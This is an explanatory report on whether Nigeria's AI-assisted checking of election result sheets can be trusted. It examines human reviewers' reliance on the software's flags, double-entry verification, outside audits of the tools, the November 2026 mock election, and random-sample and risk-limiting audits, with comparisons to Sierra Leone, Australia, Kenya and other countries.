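**The displayed answer can affect what people see.** Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one is given. If the screen shows "126" beside the photograph of the handwritten 120 that the software misread, a reviewer may see the badly closed zero as a six. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the AI's grades affected people's choices even after the researchers allowed for everything else participants knew about the applicants. This does not show that a displayed number changes how people read handwriting, but it makes the worry reasonable.

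**Overriding a flag can be riskier for the reviewer than agreeing with it.** An official who releases a flagged results sheet that turns out to be false has personally overruled a warning, while one who upholds a false alarm can blame the software for the delay. Agreeing with every flag is then the safest choice for the official, even though it holds back correct results. The incentive reverses if superiors want the count finished quickly, since each upheld flag slows it down.

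The evidence for this mechanism is weaker. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals were unwilling to challenge their employers' guidelines and asked for clearer advice on when to override an AI, but only 13 people took part, all of them volunteers. In Ann Arbor, 44 people wrote that something on their printout had changed, and five of them thought it might have been their own mistake. Such self-doubt may make people slow to contradict a machine in front of others.

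### Typing the figures twice

The best-supported remedy is to have people produce the answer themselves instead of approving one. In double entry, two people type the same figures separately, or one person types them twice, and software compares the versions. In visual checking, someone types the figures once and then looks them over for mistakes.

In *Preventing human error*, Barchard and Pace (2011) randomly assigned 195 students to double entry, visual checking or typing the figures once with no check. After training in their method, the students entered 30 data sheets. Visual checking left about 31 times as many errors as double entry and wasn't significantly better than no check.

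*Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking* (Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues, 2011), a second randomised comparison, found that visual checking left 14 times as many errors as double entry. As the title indicates, reading the figures aloud also caught more errors than visual checking. The ratio differed between the two experiments, but both found that visual checking left far more errors than double entry.

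An official who compares the software's reading with a photograph and clicks "approve" is doing a visual check. The commission could easily change this by showing the reviewer only the photograph and asking for the figure. The software would then compare the answer with its own reading and the figure typed at the polling station. A reviewer who types 120 without having seen the 126 gives much better evidence than one who agrees that the 126 looks wrong.

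Reading aloud might suit a polling station better, because it needs no second device. One official could read each figure from the signed sheet while another types it and the party agents listen. Agents with their own notes of the count could object immediately.

Neither method would expose a false figure that the presiding officer had already written on the sheet.

#### Sierra Leone's tally centres

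*Tally and Results Procedures*, a manual from Sierra Leone's National Electoral Commission, shows how double entry works with real result sheets. It covers elections at 11,122 polling stations, whose sheets went to five regional centres in sealed envelopes.

1. A clerk types the figures exactly as they appear on the paper. Software checks that the entry is complete and adds up, then tells the clerk to put a blue sticker on the sheet if it passes or a black one if it fails.
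2. A second clerk types the same figures into a blank form. The software saves them as a separate record, checks them and assigns another sticker.
3. Sheets with two blue stickers go to the archive. A sheet with a black sticker goes to a review clerk, who types the figures a third time.
4. If the sums still fail, an "audit clerk" looks for an obvious mistake by the presiding officer. The clerk needs a supervisor's approval to correct the sheet, and uses a green pen.
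5. If there is no obvious mistake, staff ask the district office for more information. The regional returning officer can order a recount.

The audit in the fourth step is an examination of a result sheet. It is not a tool audit, which would examine the software.

This procedure has several advantages over the override planned in Nigeria. The people who type the figures did not run the polling station. Party agents and observers can watch, though they may not bring phones or pens. A correction made in green ink with a supervisor's approval is much easier to explain in court than one made with correction fluid, as happened in Malawi.

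In the third step, the review clerk's screen shows both earlier entries beside the empty column, so the clerk could copy one of them or interpret the handwriting to match it. The software could easily hide those entries until the clerk has typed the third set. The second clerk can also see the colour of the first sticker, but this is a less serious weakness because the sticker does not show the figures.

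### Other remedies

**Planted errors** are sheets that the commission knows to be wrong and mixes with the others to see whether reviewers notice. If reviewers caught 80 of 100 planted errors, the commission could estimate their true detection rate at between about 71 and 87 per cent, which would give it evidence for the 80 per cent assumed above. Reviewers would also see mistakes more often, which might keep them alert, though none of the experiments described here tested this.

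Planted sheets pose a practical difficulty because reviewers behave differently if they recognise a test. *On the security of ballot marking devices* (Wallach, 2019) proposed that officials run their own tests of voting machines. Kortum and colleagues describe teams that cast scripted votes during an election and compare the printouts with the script. Kortum and colleagues also warn that malicious software might detect a tester who votes unusually fast, and then work correctly. Planted sheets would likewise need realistic handwriting, photographs and polling unit codes so that reviewers don't recognise them.

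A false sheet with a real code must never enter the count, and a losing party would be alarmed to learn that the commission had made one. It would be safer to test reviewers before the election, on copies of old sheets, at the same time of day and pace as the real work.

**A second reviewer** can raise or lower the share of errors caught, depending on the rule for disagreements. If the software flags 90 per cent of errors and one reviewer upholds 80 per cent of correct flags, 72 per cent of errors are caught. Suppose a second reviewer also upholds 80 per cent, and the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. If either reviewer can uphold a flag, 96 per cent of correct flags stand and the share of errors caught rises to 86 per cent. If both must agree, only 64 per cent of correct flags stand and the share falls to 58 per cent.

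If either reviewer can keep a flag in place, adding a second reviewer almost doubles the number of correct sheets held back, from about 330 to 660, assuming each wrongly upholds 2 per cent of false alarms. If both must agree, the number falls to about seven. Under either rule, a second reviewer who can see the first one's decision may repeat the same mistakes. A commission that promises two reviewers should therefore have them decide separately and send disagreements to a third person.

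Requiring reviewers to give a reason for each override would make overrides easier to investigate, but it probably would not make reviewers more careful. In Ann Arbor, voters who were asked if they had carefully reviewed each choice reported few errors unless they also had a list to check against. A reviewer given a menu of reasons might similarly choose "unclear handwriting" every time. It would be better to require reviewers to type the figure on the photograph and mark the digit that the software misread, which is difficult to do without looking.

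Training alone seems insufficient. Barchard and Pace's students were trained in visual checking, but the checking still failed. The experiment in *The Parliament Magazine* found that explaining the program and giving people several rounds of practice did not teach them to reject its bad advice. Evidence on general explanations of AI is mixed. The 2024 analysis found that they made no significant difference, while the 2026 analysis associated them with larger improvements in human performance.

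An explanation that the reviewer can test is more promising. A reviewer who is told that the scores add up to 239 but the total is given as 240 knows where to look, whereas an anomaly score of 0.76 doesn't show what to check. Training could also include feedback, which the professionals interviewed by the Joint Research Centre said they lacked. Reviewers can't learn from their mistakes if they never find out which of the flags they dismissed were correct.

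### From the laboratory to a polling station at night

The size of an effect in a laboratory may not carry over to an election. On real result sheets, double entry might leave a tenth as many errors as visual checking, or a fiftieth. But visual checking is still unlikely to be the better method. Its main weakness is that people can approve a figure without reading it, and they would be more likely to do that late on election night than in a classroom. The 98.7 per cent detection rate in Kortum's experiment is a less reliable guide, because the participants had printed names, good light and only one ballot.

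People may be more motivated to catch errors in a real election than in the experiments. Kortum and colleagues argue that more real voters would check because they care more about their votes than participants in a mock election do, but the brief inspections in the Princeton article suggest that the difference is not large. Party agents have a stronger motive. An agent who saw the party get 120 votes and wants it to win has good reason to notice if only 119 are recorded. The experiments included no such agents and may therefore underestimate what a polling station with several alert agents could catch. But agents can be absent, or care only about errors that hurt their own party.

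The most important difference is that these experiments tested people who had no reason to hide an error. A presiding officer who has falsified a result will not uphold a correct flag on it. Suppose that half the wrong sheets are honest mistakes and half are deliberate, and that each presiding officer reviews the flags on their own sheet. Honest officers uphold 80 per cent of the correct flags and dishonest ones uphold none:

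0.90 × (0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0) = 0.36

The share of errors caught falls from 72 to 36 per cent, and almost all the deliberately wrong results that remain are on sheets that a person has "verified". To change this, the automated check's flag has to go to someone who did not fill in the sheet, as it does in Sierra Leone. Better screens, more time and training would not change it.

Walter recommends using human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harmful outcomes in the case at hand. A commission could test how well its reviewers perform in one evening, with temporary staff, ordinary phones and a few hundred old result sheets, some of them altered. The test should begin after the staff have worked a full day, and should include sheets with errors that the software does not flag.

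## Who audits the tools, and what have the audits found?

A commission that tests its own reviewers learns something useful, but it is still assessing its own work. A tool audit needs outsiders, who would examine Nigeria's "AI auditing tools".

### What different audits can prove

In security testing, auditors look for ways to alter the software, its settings or its data. They read the source code, try to break into the servers, and check that devices in the field run the version they examined. These tests can find weaknesses but can't prove that none remain. They also don't measure accuracy, so secure software may still misread a handwritten 120 as 126.

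To test accuracy, auditors run the software on result sheets whose correct figures they already know, then count the errors it misses and the false alarms it raises. Suppose they copy 2,000 old result sheets, write false figures on 200 of the copies, and photograph them all with ordinary phones. If the software flags 180 of the 200 wrong sheets, it misses 10 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 15 per cent. If it also flags 90 of the 1,800 correct sheets, its false alarm rate is 5 per cent. These rates apply only to similar sheets and to the same version and settings of the software. If the supplier changes the threshold for flagging a sheet, the auditors need to run the test again.

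A review of the logs shows how people handled the flags. It might show that one official cleared 300 flags in ten minutes, or that overrides suddenly became common after midnight. It can't find errors the software failed to flag, because those left no decision to examine. The log must also keep entries that were flagged and then changed. If an officer types 180, gets a flag and then types 120, a log that stores only the final entry omits the change a reviewer would most want to see.

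Auditors can test the whole process at once by comparing released results with paper records, as EY did with ballot papers in its audit of Australia's Senate count. This comparison catches an error whether the software, a reviewer or a typing clerk caused it, though finding the cause takes more work. The errors it can reveal depend on which paper records the auditors use. In Nigeria, checking the result sheets would have exposed the wrong total in Obio/Akpor, but only the ballots could expose a sheet that the presiding officer had falsified.

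International observers are unlikely to audit the tools themselves. Under the European Union's guidelines, its election analysts are not supposed to conduct audits or certifications. They observe the process, assess information from the election commission and others, and can report whether an independent audit took place.

### Nigeria's promise and the demands for an audit

On 14 October, Amupitan promised that AI tools would undergo rigorous audits before deployment. Ajayi reports that he was referring to tools for "logistics, database management or operational support". Result checking is not on that list, although "operational support" could include it. Eight days before he made this promise, the commission had announced that its AI auditing tools were already part of results verification. If the promise covers those tools, their audit should have come before that announcement. The commission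 does not appear to have named an auditor or published a report, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone audited the tools.

He made the promise at a forum that the election-monitoring group Yiaga Africa organised with the commission and other partners. According to allAfrica (2026), the forum's closing communiqué went further, calling for independent audits before the election, stress tests of the systems that upload and transmit results, and checks of technology vendors' claims about their products. It also called for the commission to publish a protocol covering each step from capturing Form EC8A to resolving discrepancies, including any use of AI to extract figures.

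The forum's outcome document includes independent audits among its recommendations, but they are not among the commission's commitments reported by allAfrica (2026). Those commitments are to finish its AI governance framework, adopt a binding principle of human oversight and use AI against cyberattacks.

The forum also wanted any alert about an anomalous result to lead to human investigation instead of automatic rejection. Amupitan described a stricter system in London on 12 November. If a result is inaccurate at the polling unit, "it will not go to IReV at all", he said, according to Nairametrics' *INEC schedules nationwide mock accreditation for November 28 ahead of 2027 polls* (2026). He added that citizens could trust any result that appeared on the portal. This implies that the software misses no errors, which only an accuracy test could support. The claim is almost certainly too strong,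 because a sheet on which an officer has moved votes between parties can pass every arithmetic rule.

#### Atiku's petition

Atiku Abubakar made the most detailed demands in the letter he publicised on 19 November. He is a candidate for president, and doubts about the software could help him contest a defeat. But several of his requests match those of a forum that the commission helped organise, so his interest in the matter is not a good reason to dismiss them.

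He asked the commission to let independent security experts, party technologists and civil society groups examine the source code, training data and decision logs, according to allAfrica. He also wanted to know what triggers a flag, who set the threshold and who can change it. He asked for a published procedure under which the commission would, for each flagged sheet, name the reviewer, record the decision, notify the parties and allow a prompt challenge. He also asked for a dashboard where parties could follow flags and blocked uploads live.

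Some of these items would be more useful to an auditor than others. The source code would show the arithmetic rules and what happens after a flag, but much less about how well a neural network reads handwriting, which depends on numbers the network has learned from examples. To assess that, auditors would need the trained network itself and, ideally, permission to run it on their own sheets. The training data could show whether the examples included handwriting from all parts of the country. Decision logs would be the best evidence on human oversight, but before a national exercise they could come only from pilots such as those in Ekiti and Osun.

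The reported demands do not include figures on how often the software raises false alarms or misses errors. This is surprising, since most voters would learn more from those two rates, measured in a proper test, than from access to the code.

Atiku wanted the audit finished before a national rehearsal on 28 November, nine days after he publicised the letter. That was too little time to arrange access, let alone examine a system with several components. *Professor Àmúpìtàn*, a Tribune Online opinion column by a developer of AI systems, proposes the more realistic remedy of postponing any system that cannot pass an independent review before 16 January. The column also notes that opening a system to the parties shortly before an election achieves little if they lack the time or expertise to examine it.

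The commission does not appear to have published an answer to the letter. Atiku had also asked the National Assembly to question the commission. Lawmakers discussed the electronic result sheet at their hearing on 30 November, but reports of the hearing mostly concern the sheet's legal status. The Socio-Economic Rights and Accountability Project, a Nigerian advocacy group, has since given the commission seven days to disclose technical reports, according to HeadTopics' *INEC and APC Reject Fake 2027 Mock Election Results* (2026).

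Outside groups that use AI to add up results face the same question. According to allAfrica, Yiaga's executive director, Samson Itodo, told the October forum that their systems should be accurate, transparent and auditable. No outside audit of Mundx's software seems to be public either, so its high flag rates in Ekiti and Osun warrant the same caution as the commission's claims.

### The November rehearsal

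The commission planned its mock exercise for 17,676 polling units, two in each of the country's 8,838 registration areas, according to Legit.ng's *INEC mock election 2026* (2026). This was about a tenth of all units. Voters went through accreditation and marked dummy ballots, and officials then uploaded the results. In Tribune Online's *INEC to test BVAS, IReV, electronic EC8A in 17,676 polling units*, Itodo said the commission was using the electronic result sheet nationally for the first time.

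By 9:10 pm, more than six hours after the exercise ended, 14,726 of 17,614 expected results had reached the portal, according to a Substack post by kolaking that appears to reproduce a report by the newspaper Vanguard. Those results are 83.6 per cent of the expected total, but the post prints 83.32 per cent, which is close to their share of the 17,676 planned units. If the same share of presidential results were late in January, about 29,000 polling units would be missing from the portal at that hour.

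There will be about 530,000 sheets then, thirty times the number expected in the rehearsal. As Itodo pointed out, each unit will have separate sheets for the presidential, Senate and House of Representatives elections.

#### What the observers found

Yiaga observed 300 of the units. According to Tribune Online's *Yiaga Africa questions INEC's preparedness as BVAS glitches, others mar mock election*, Yiaga said in its preliminary statement that the accreditation devices worked well in most of these units. It welcomed the new safeguards on the quality of scanned sheets, but warned that some of the safeguards prevented officials from scanning and uploading results when the sheet did not match the device's configuration.

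These refusals are the best public evidence so far that the blocks work in the field, but they are also a reason for concern. A device may have refused a sheet because an official had brought the wrong one, or it may have refused a correct sheet because of an outdated polling unit code. Yiaga found that the portal lacked 47 registration areas and 453 polling units, according to HeadTopics' *Yiaga Africa Flags INEC Mock Accreditation Lapses Ahead of 2027 Polls* (2026). The press accounts mention blocked sheets in "some" of the 300 units but do not give a number, so the refusals could have been rare or common.

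Yiaga also asked for a control to stop officials from uploading results before 2:30 pm, the earliest time the guidelines allow. The request suggests that its observers saw early uploads. If so, the software blocked some sheets over their configuration but accepted early uploads that a simple time check could have stopped.

Many other problems could keep a result from arriving. Some officials came hours late. A device in Sokoto State stopped for about an hour until staff replaced its SIM card, and a presiding officer in Kano State declined to upload results at the polling unit. Other officials used their own phones' hotspots, which may have increased the number of uploads but also raised questions about security.

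#### Why it was not an accuracy test

The upload rate does not measure how often the software was right. The table gives two invented versions of the same evening. In both, about 170 of the 17,614 sheets are wrong and 14,726 reach the portal.

| | Accurate software, poor network | Inaccurate software, good network |
|---|---|---|
| Not sent because of network or staffing problems | 2,800 | 700 |
| Wrong sheets blocked | 80 | 10 |
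| Correct sheets blocked | 8 | 2,178 |
| Sheets uploaded | 14,726 | 14,726 |
| Wrong sheets among those uploaded | about 90 | about 160 |

The commission mainly needs better network coverage in the first version, while in the second it should not use the software in January. Someone who knows only the upload rate cannot tell the two apart, and better software on a poor network would produce an equally low rate. Neither version includes overrides. If officials had dismissed thousands of flags to get their results through, more sheets would have arrived and the evening would have looked successful.

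The sheets were probably also too easy to be a good test. Itodo estimated turnout at between 5 and 10 per cent, according to HeadTopics' *Yiaga Africa Warns INEC of 2027 Election Risks After Mock Exercise*. At one unit in Benue State, 6 of 833 registered voters took part. A presiding officer who adds up six votes is unlikely to make a mistake, and the software has to read very few digits. High accuracy on such sheets would be a poor guide to accuracy at a unit with 400 votes spread over a dozen parties.

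The commission's spokesman described the rehearsal as a test of technology, processes and logistics, according to allAfrica. The commission did not call it an accuracy test. The rehearsal was a reasonable way to find late deliveries and weak networks, and it found both.

Yiaga's report on the rehearsal before the 2023 election found that only 16 of the 94 result sheets uploaded were clear and readable, according to Legit.ng's *Mock accreditation* (2023). Yiaga asked the commission to publish its reports on the testing and on what it had done about the problems. A similar count for 2026 would at least show whether the image checks have improved the photographs.

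Political parties have started to raise technical questions too. *A dress rehearsal in an empty hall* (Shaakaa, 2026) reports a complaint by the African Democratic Congress, Atiku's party, that 37,712 uploaded mock sheets had no visible camera, time or location data. That is more than twice the number of expected results, perhaps because the party counted several images or pages for each unit. Even if the public images lack this data, the commission's own copies may still have it, because websites often strip it from photographs. An auditor with access to the original files could check this quickly.

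### Audits in other countries

In Australia, one critical audit led to regular ones. Parliament changed the Senate voting system in March 2016, which left the electoral commission only a few months to introduce ballot scanning before the July election. The Australian National Audit Office, which reports to Parliament, found in an audit published in January 2018 that the commission had accepted more IT security risk than it usually tolerated and had paid too little attention to whether it could detect a compromise of the system. The office recommended that the commission verify the scanned data at later elections and report the findings.

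A 2021 law then required an independent security assessment of the Senate counting systems and checks of sampled ballot papers against their electronic data. EY's 2025 estimate comes from these checks, and anyone can compare it with the figure for the next election. The two requirements complement each other, because a secure system can still misread ballots, and an accurate count in one election doesn't prove that nobody could tamper with the next one.

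The Philippines has relied more on opening the code. A 2007 election law requires its election commission to let interested parties and groups do their own review of the automated voting system's source code, which seems close to what Atiku wants. Access came late, however. The Supreme Court ordered the commission to give the code to a policy group, the Center for People Empowerment in Governance, in September 2010, four months after the first national election under the system.

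A review of the code would probably have missed the most serious fault of that election, because the fault was in the settings. About a week before polling day, routine tests on ballots marked with known votes showed that the counting machines were misreading them. The memory cards had been configured wrongly, and the supplier had to replace about 76,000 of them. A similar error could explain the block that Yiaga observed in Nigeria, where sheets and device configurations did not match.

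Mexico's preliminary results programme, known as PREP, resembles Nigeria's system more closely because it takes its figures from polling station tally sheets and publishes them on election night. These preliminary figures have no legal force. The national election regulations require an outside auditor, usually a university, to test the software. The auditor must run "black-box" tests, entering data and checking the output without relying on the code, and look for vulnerabilities, including by trying to break in.

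The black-box tests can show that the software processes a typed 120 correctly and adds it to the right total, but not how often staff type 119 when the sheet shows 120, or how accurately software would read a blurred photograph. Nigeria would therefore need to include real photographs and handwriting in any test based on Mexico's. The requirement for an outside auditor would still be worth copying, because the commission could not cancel the audit when time runs short.

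### The American draft standards

In 2026, the United States Election Assistance Commission consulted on its draft *Voluntary National Standards for Election Audits*. Most of the audits the draft covers examine the conduct or results of an election, so they are broader than tool audits, but comparing paper results with machine results is both an election audit and a tool audit.

Lutz (2026), in *Comment on: Election Audit Standards*, criticised the draft as a set of principles with no measurable procedures or criteria for deciding whether an audit complies. Raymond Lutz directs Citizens' Oversight, an advocacy group that promotes audits of its own design. He suggested changing "standards" to "principles" in the draft's title and writing separate technical standards.

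The criticism is fair if the draft is as he describes it. One auditor might test a result checker on 20 clean sheets and another on 2,000 photographs from every region, and both could claim to have followed the principle of an effective audit. The commission could reply that states have different laws and equipment, and that few would use a voluntary guide with too many numbers. Technical standards like those Lutz proposes could answer that objection, since each state could choose the ones that suit its equipment.

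His own additions set few numerical limits. Most specify what an auditor must record, and these are useful. Auditors would report who appointed them, how officials chose any contractor, how much the audit covered and what it might have missed. They would also write down every value when they observe it, including repeated measurements, which would make it harder to run a test three times and report only the best score.

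Lutz also describes a way to check in public that a device is running the approved software. It uses a hash, a short code calculated from a file, which changes if anyone changes the file. Officials show observers the device and its serial number, obtain the approved hash from an independent source and read it aloud. The device then produces its own hash, and everyone compares the two. A mismatch means the file is not the approved one. A match is slightly less reliable, because a compromised device could display the expected hash, so calculating the hash on separate equipment would be safer.

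A check like this would be important in Nigeria, because an audit done in the capital gives voters little assurance if their polling unit's device runs a different version from the one audited.

### Secrecy and disclosure

Commissions have reasons to keep some details secret. A dishonest official could exploit a published tolerance, an attacker could use a published weakness before anyone has repaired it, and a supplier may own the code. Under the EU's guidelines, disclosure should be compatible with security and intellectual property, but parties and other interested groups should still have enough information to form an opinion on how the technology performs.

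The argument for secrecy is weakest where the main threat comes from insiders. Officials like those Nigeria's commission blames for the false register entries can learn how the software behaves by using it, and may find its tolerance after a few wrong entries. In that case, secrecy mainly hides the tolerance from party agents and journalists.

It makes more sense to decide item by item what to keep confidential. Auditors could examine the source code, network and unrepaired weaknesses under a confidentiality agreement, as long as they choose the tests and can publish their conclusions without the commission's approval. Error rates should be public because candidates need them to judge whether their votes might be held back. A cheat is unlikely to benefit from knowing that the software wrongly flags 5 per cent of correct sheets.

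Thresholds are the hardest case, because they are useful both to a cheat and to an auditor who suspects bias. A hash can help here too. Before the election, the commission would put all the settings and a long random number in a file, and publish the file's hash. After the declaration, it would publish the file itself, early enough for a losing party to use it in court. Anyone could then recalculate the hash to check whether the settings had changed. Without the random number, a curious official could calculate the hash for every plausible threshold until one matched.

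### The figures a commission would have to publish

A single total is rarely enough to judge the software or the people who oversee it. If a commission reports 500 overrides, they may reflect careful review if the software raised 600 flags and most were false alarms, or a few isolated cases if it raised 60,000. The table lists the figures that would let outsiders judge both.

| When | Figure | What it would show |
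|---|---|---|
| Before the election | Number of correct and wrong sheets in the accuracy test, and how the auditors chose and photographed them | Whether the test resembled real conditions |
| | Share of wrong sheets not flagged, for each type of error | How much the software misses |
| | Share of correct sheets flagged, by region | Whether some areas face more delays than others |
| | Share of known errors that reviewers caught | Whether human review works |
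| After the election, by local government area | Sheets expected, uploaded, pending and blocked, with the length of each delay | Whether blocks kept results from the public |
| | Flags for each reason | Which checks caused the most work |
| | Flags upheld, corrected and overridden, with the role of the person who decided | How much officials relied on the software, and who had the last word |
| | Time spent on each decision | Whether reviewers could have looked at the sheets |
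| | Errors in a random sample of unflagged sheets | How much the software and the reviewers missed together |
| | Mismatches between published figures and paper | How accurate the whole process was |
| Both | Software version, date of each change and reason for it | Whether the audit still applies |

These figures can still mislead. A low override rate may mean that the flags were accurate, or that officials were afraid to overrule the software. The sample of unflagged sheets is probably the most valuable row and the easiest to leave out, because no one complains when a sheet isn't flagged.

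Nigeria's commission could produce some of the figures from the rehearsal before 16 January. It has thousands of real photographs, the figures officials typed, and presumably a record of what the software flagged. Two clerks separately typing the figures from 2,000 randomly chosen sheets, at two minutes each, would take about 133 hours in total, less than two days for ten people. An outside group such as Yiaga could choose the sheets and compare the clerks' figures with the software's. The low turnout would make the results look better than they should, so the sample should include some fuller sheets from Ekiti and Osun. It should also include sheets that the devices blocked, because the software may have been wrong about those, and a sample taken only from the portal would leave them out.

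## How can a result be checked without trusting the tool?

Even after a good tool audit, voters have to trust that the auditors missed nothing important and that every device ran the audited version. *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems* (Rivest and Wack, 2006) proposed a standard that avoids this. A voting system is software-independent if an undetected software fault cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome.

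Under this definition, the software may be faulty as long as evidence outside it would reveal a wrong outcome. A system with paper ballots can pass, but a touch-screen machine that keeps votes only in its memory fails because there is nothing else to count. Testing the software is not a substitute for this evidence. Rivest and Wack mention a voting system that officials expected to hold 10,000 votes but held only 3,000. It lost 4,400 votes, and part of the election had to be repeated. A test with a few hundred votes would probably not have found the limit.

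People can find an error in a paper record only if they check the sheet that contains it. Reviewing flagged sheets doesn't ensure this, because the software determines which sheets the reviewers see. If a faulty update stops it from flagging sheets with more votes than accredited voters, the reviewers' screens will look the same as if no polling unit had reported too many votes. If people choose sheets by rolling dice instead, a wrong sheet is as likely to be checked as any other.

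Rivest and Wack call a system strongly software-independent if officials can also correct the error without holding another election. Nigeria could meet this condition before the declaration, while collation officers can still check the paper records. After the declaration, the commission can review a result only for duress or a wilful breach, so a court would have to correct an unintentional software error.

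The definition doesn't specify which evidence to trust. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) notes that a paper system is no more convincing than a paperless one if nobody ensures that the paper is complete and intact. *SOBA* (2011), which describes a method for auditing ballots, extends the definition's idea from software to election staff. This matters in Nigeria, where the commission blames its own officers for false entries in the voter register.

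### Checking a random sample of sheets

If 1 per cent of accepted result sheets are wrong, a randomly drawn sheet has a 0.99 chance of being right, and the chance that n sheets are all right is about 0.99^n. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent are wrong, that chance must be no more than 5 per cent:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

To show that fewer than 1 per cent of all sheets are wrong, accepting a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, all 299 sheets in the sample must be right. Showing that fewer than 0.1 per cent are wrong takes 2,995 correct sheets (ln 0.05 / ln 0.999). *Graph-Based Audits for Meek Single Transferable Vote Elections*, a 2026 paper on a more complicated voting system, derives a shortcut for samples with no errors. The highest plausible error rate is about ln(1/α)/n, where α is the accepted chance of being wrong and n is the number of sheets checked.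 When α is 5 per cent, that is roughly 3/n. The total number of sheets hardly matters, so 299 would be enough for the 1 per cent test in Nigeria, with its 176,846 polling units, or in a country with a tenth as many.

If any of the 299 sheets is wrong, the test fails. A commission could plan to check 473 sheets instead and allow one error, but it must decide this before the draw. If officials keep adding sheets until the test passes, the chance of a false assurance rises above 5 per cent.

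Whoever checks the result must also decide what to compare. Checking the published figures against the signed sheet takes a few minutes, but detecting a sheet that the presiding officer falsified requires recounting the ballots. At 400 ballots per polling unit, recounting 299 units would mean counting about 120,000 ballots.

A low error rate doesn't prove that the right candidate won. An error rate of 1 per cent would affect about 1,770 of Nigeria's sheets. If each moved 140 votes from one candidate to another, as in the falsified sheet described earlier, the gap between them would change by about 495,000 votes. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent, it would change by about 50,000.

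The draw has to be fair. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) recommends that several people supply digits, for instance by rolling dice, and that auditors enter these in a public formula that generates the sample, so anyone can repeat the calculation. The commission should publish all the figures before the draw, because otherwise an official could quietly correct the selected ones. A sheet that staff can't find should count as wrong, or a dishonest official could pass the test by losing it.

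### Risk-limiting audits

A risk-limiting audit tests whether the declared winner won. People examine randomly chosen paper ballots until there is strong enough evidence that the declared winner won, or until they have counted every ballot by hand, in which case the hand count replaces the declared result. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome. With a limit of 5 per cent, a wrong outcome has at least a 95 per cent chance of leading to a full count. Lindeman and Stark warn that people sometimes mistake the risk limit for the chance that the final result is wrong.

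In a ballot-comparison audit, people read each sampled ballot and compare it with the system's record of that same ballot. Mohanty, Akinyokun and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Indian Elections*, give the rule for stopping. If every ballot matches its record, the sample size is:

n = 2γ × ln(1/α) / μ

Here α is the risk limit and μ is the margin, meaning the winner's lead divided by all the ballots, including invalid ones. Auditors set γ in advance, usually at 1.03905. A higher value makes the initial sample larger but reduces the extra work after a serious error. At a 5 per cent risk limit:

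n = 2 × 1.03905 × 2.996 / μ = 6.23 / μ

The audit must check 312 ballots if the margin is 2 per cent and 1,246 if it is 0.5 per cent. Errors in the system's records increase the number. At a 2 per cent margin, the audit needs about 68 more ballots if the system recorded a blank ballot as a vote for the winner, and about 341 more if it recorded a vote for the runner-up as one for the winner.

Merced County in California used this method in 2011, at a 10 per cent risk limit. Its voting system could not report how it had read each ballot, so the county scanned all 7,120 ballots and a doctoral student wrote software to read the images. The student's totals gave the same winners as the county's. The auditors put his readings online, drew 198 ballots at random and found that every one matched his reading of it. This confirmed the result without trusting either the county's software or the student's.

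#### Hand-counted polling stations

The audit needs intact paper ballots, a list of where each batch is stored and how many ballots it contains, and a record of how the system read every ballot. Nigeria's polling units count by hand and write down only totals, not how officials read each ballot, so a commission cannot use the 312-ballot calculation directly.

Danish officials sorted ballots into labelled bundles by vote, so each bundle's label serves as the record for every ballot inside. An auditor who pulls a ballot from candidate A's bundle and finds a vote for candidate B has found an error. This method works well if the ballot has only one contest and the voter makes one choice.

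Another design is to recount whole polling stations and compare the totals, but this can work poorly in small contests. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes an early audit of a local measure in Marin County that sampled 12 of 16 batches and still could only limit the risk to 25 per cent. A national election has far more polling stations to draw from. In *Risk-Limiting Audits*, a guide for the International Foundation for Electoral Systems, Shein and Brown (2021) note that auditing 10,000 ballots from 20 batches may be easier than finding 1,000 individual ballots in hundreds of batches.

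Auditors can also ignore the records and look at random ballots to see whether the winner is ahead, as a pollster would. Lindeman and Stark calculate that, at a 10 per cent risk limit, this takes about 120 ballots on average if the winner has 60 per cent of the vote, and 3,860 if the winner has 52 per cent. A comparison audit of a 52–48 result would need only 120.

A newer method may combine the advantages of checking individual ballots and using batch totals. Stark (2023) shows how to compare individual ballots when only polling station totals exist. In his example of a presidential election in California, the method checks about 70 ballots, compared with 26,700 if whole batches are recounted. The margin there was wide, so a close race would need a larger sample. In Nigeria, even 70 ballots could be in 70 boxes hundreds of kilometres apart.

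### Public result sheets in Kenya

If a commission posts every result sheet, people who trust neither its software nor its staff can add up the results themselves. The value of this became clear in Kenya after the Supreme Court, on 1 September 2017, annulled the presidential election by four votes to two. According to Adeniyi, the majority found that the commission could not adequately explain whether it had electronically transmitted the result form, Form 34A, from every polling station, as the law required.

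For the August 2022 election, the commission put images of the forms from more than 46,000 polling stations on a public portal. Raila Odinga challenged William Ruto's victory, and the Supreme Court compared forms on the portal with the paper forms delivered to the national tallying centre. It found no significant differences. This is good evidence that nobody altered the paper forms on the way, because a cheat would have had to change the images too, but the comparison could not reveal whether a form was already false when the officer photographed it.

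Although the forms were public, news organisations that added them up from the portal disagreed about who was ahead, and the Media Council stepped in. The organisations may have added up the forms in different orders, which can change a partial total, as in Bolivia. Four of the seven electoral commissioners also disowned the result shortly before it was declared.

### Rivers State in 2023

The sheets posted for Obio/Akpor in Nigeria's Rivers State contradicted the declared total. Premium Times reviewed 1,116 of the 1,211 polling units, and the BBC did its own count.

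| Obio/Akpor, presidential election | Tinubu | Obi |
|---|---|---|
| Declared by the commission | 80,239 | 3,829 |
| Premium Times' count of posted sheets | 17,158 | 73,311 |
| BBC's count of posted sheets | 17,293 | 74,033 |

The two counts differ by about 1 per cent. The sheets missing from Premium Times' review cannot explain the declared result. More sheets could only add votes, as the BBC pointed out about its own count, but Obi's declared total was almost 70,000 votes lower than his total on the sheets. Tinubu would have needed about 660 votes from each of the 95 missing units, whereas the two candidates together averaged 81 votes per unit in those that Premium Times reviewed.

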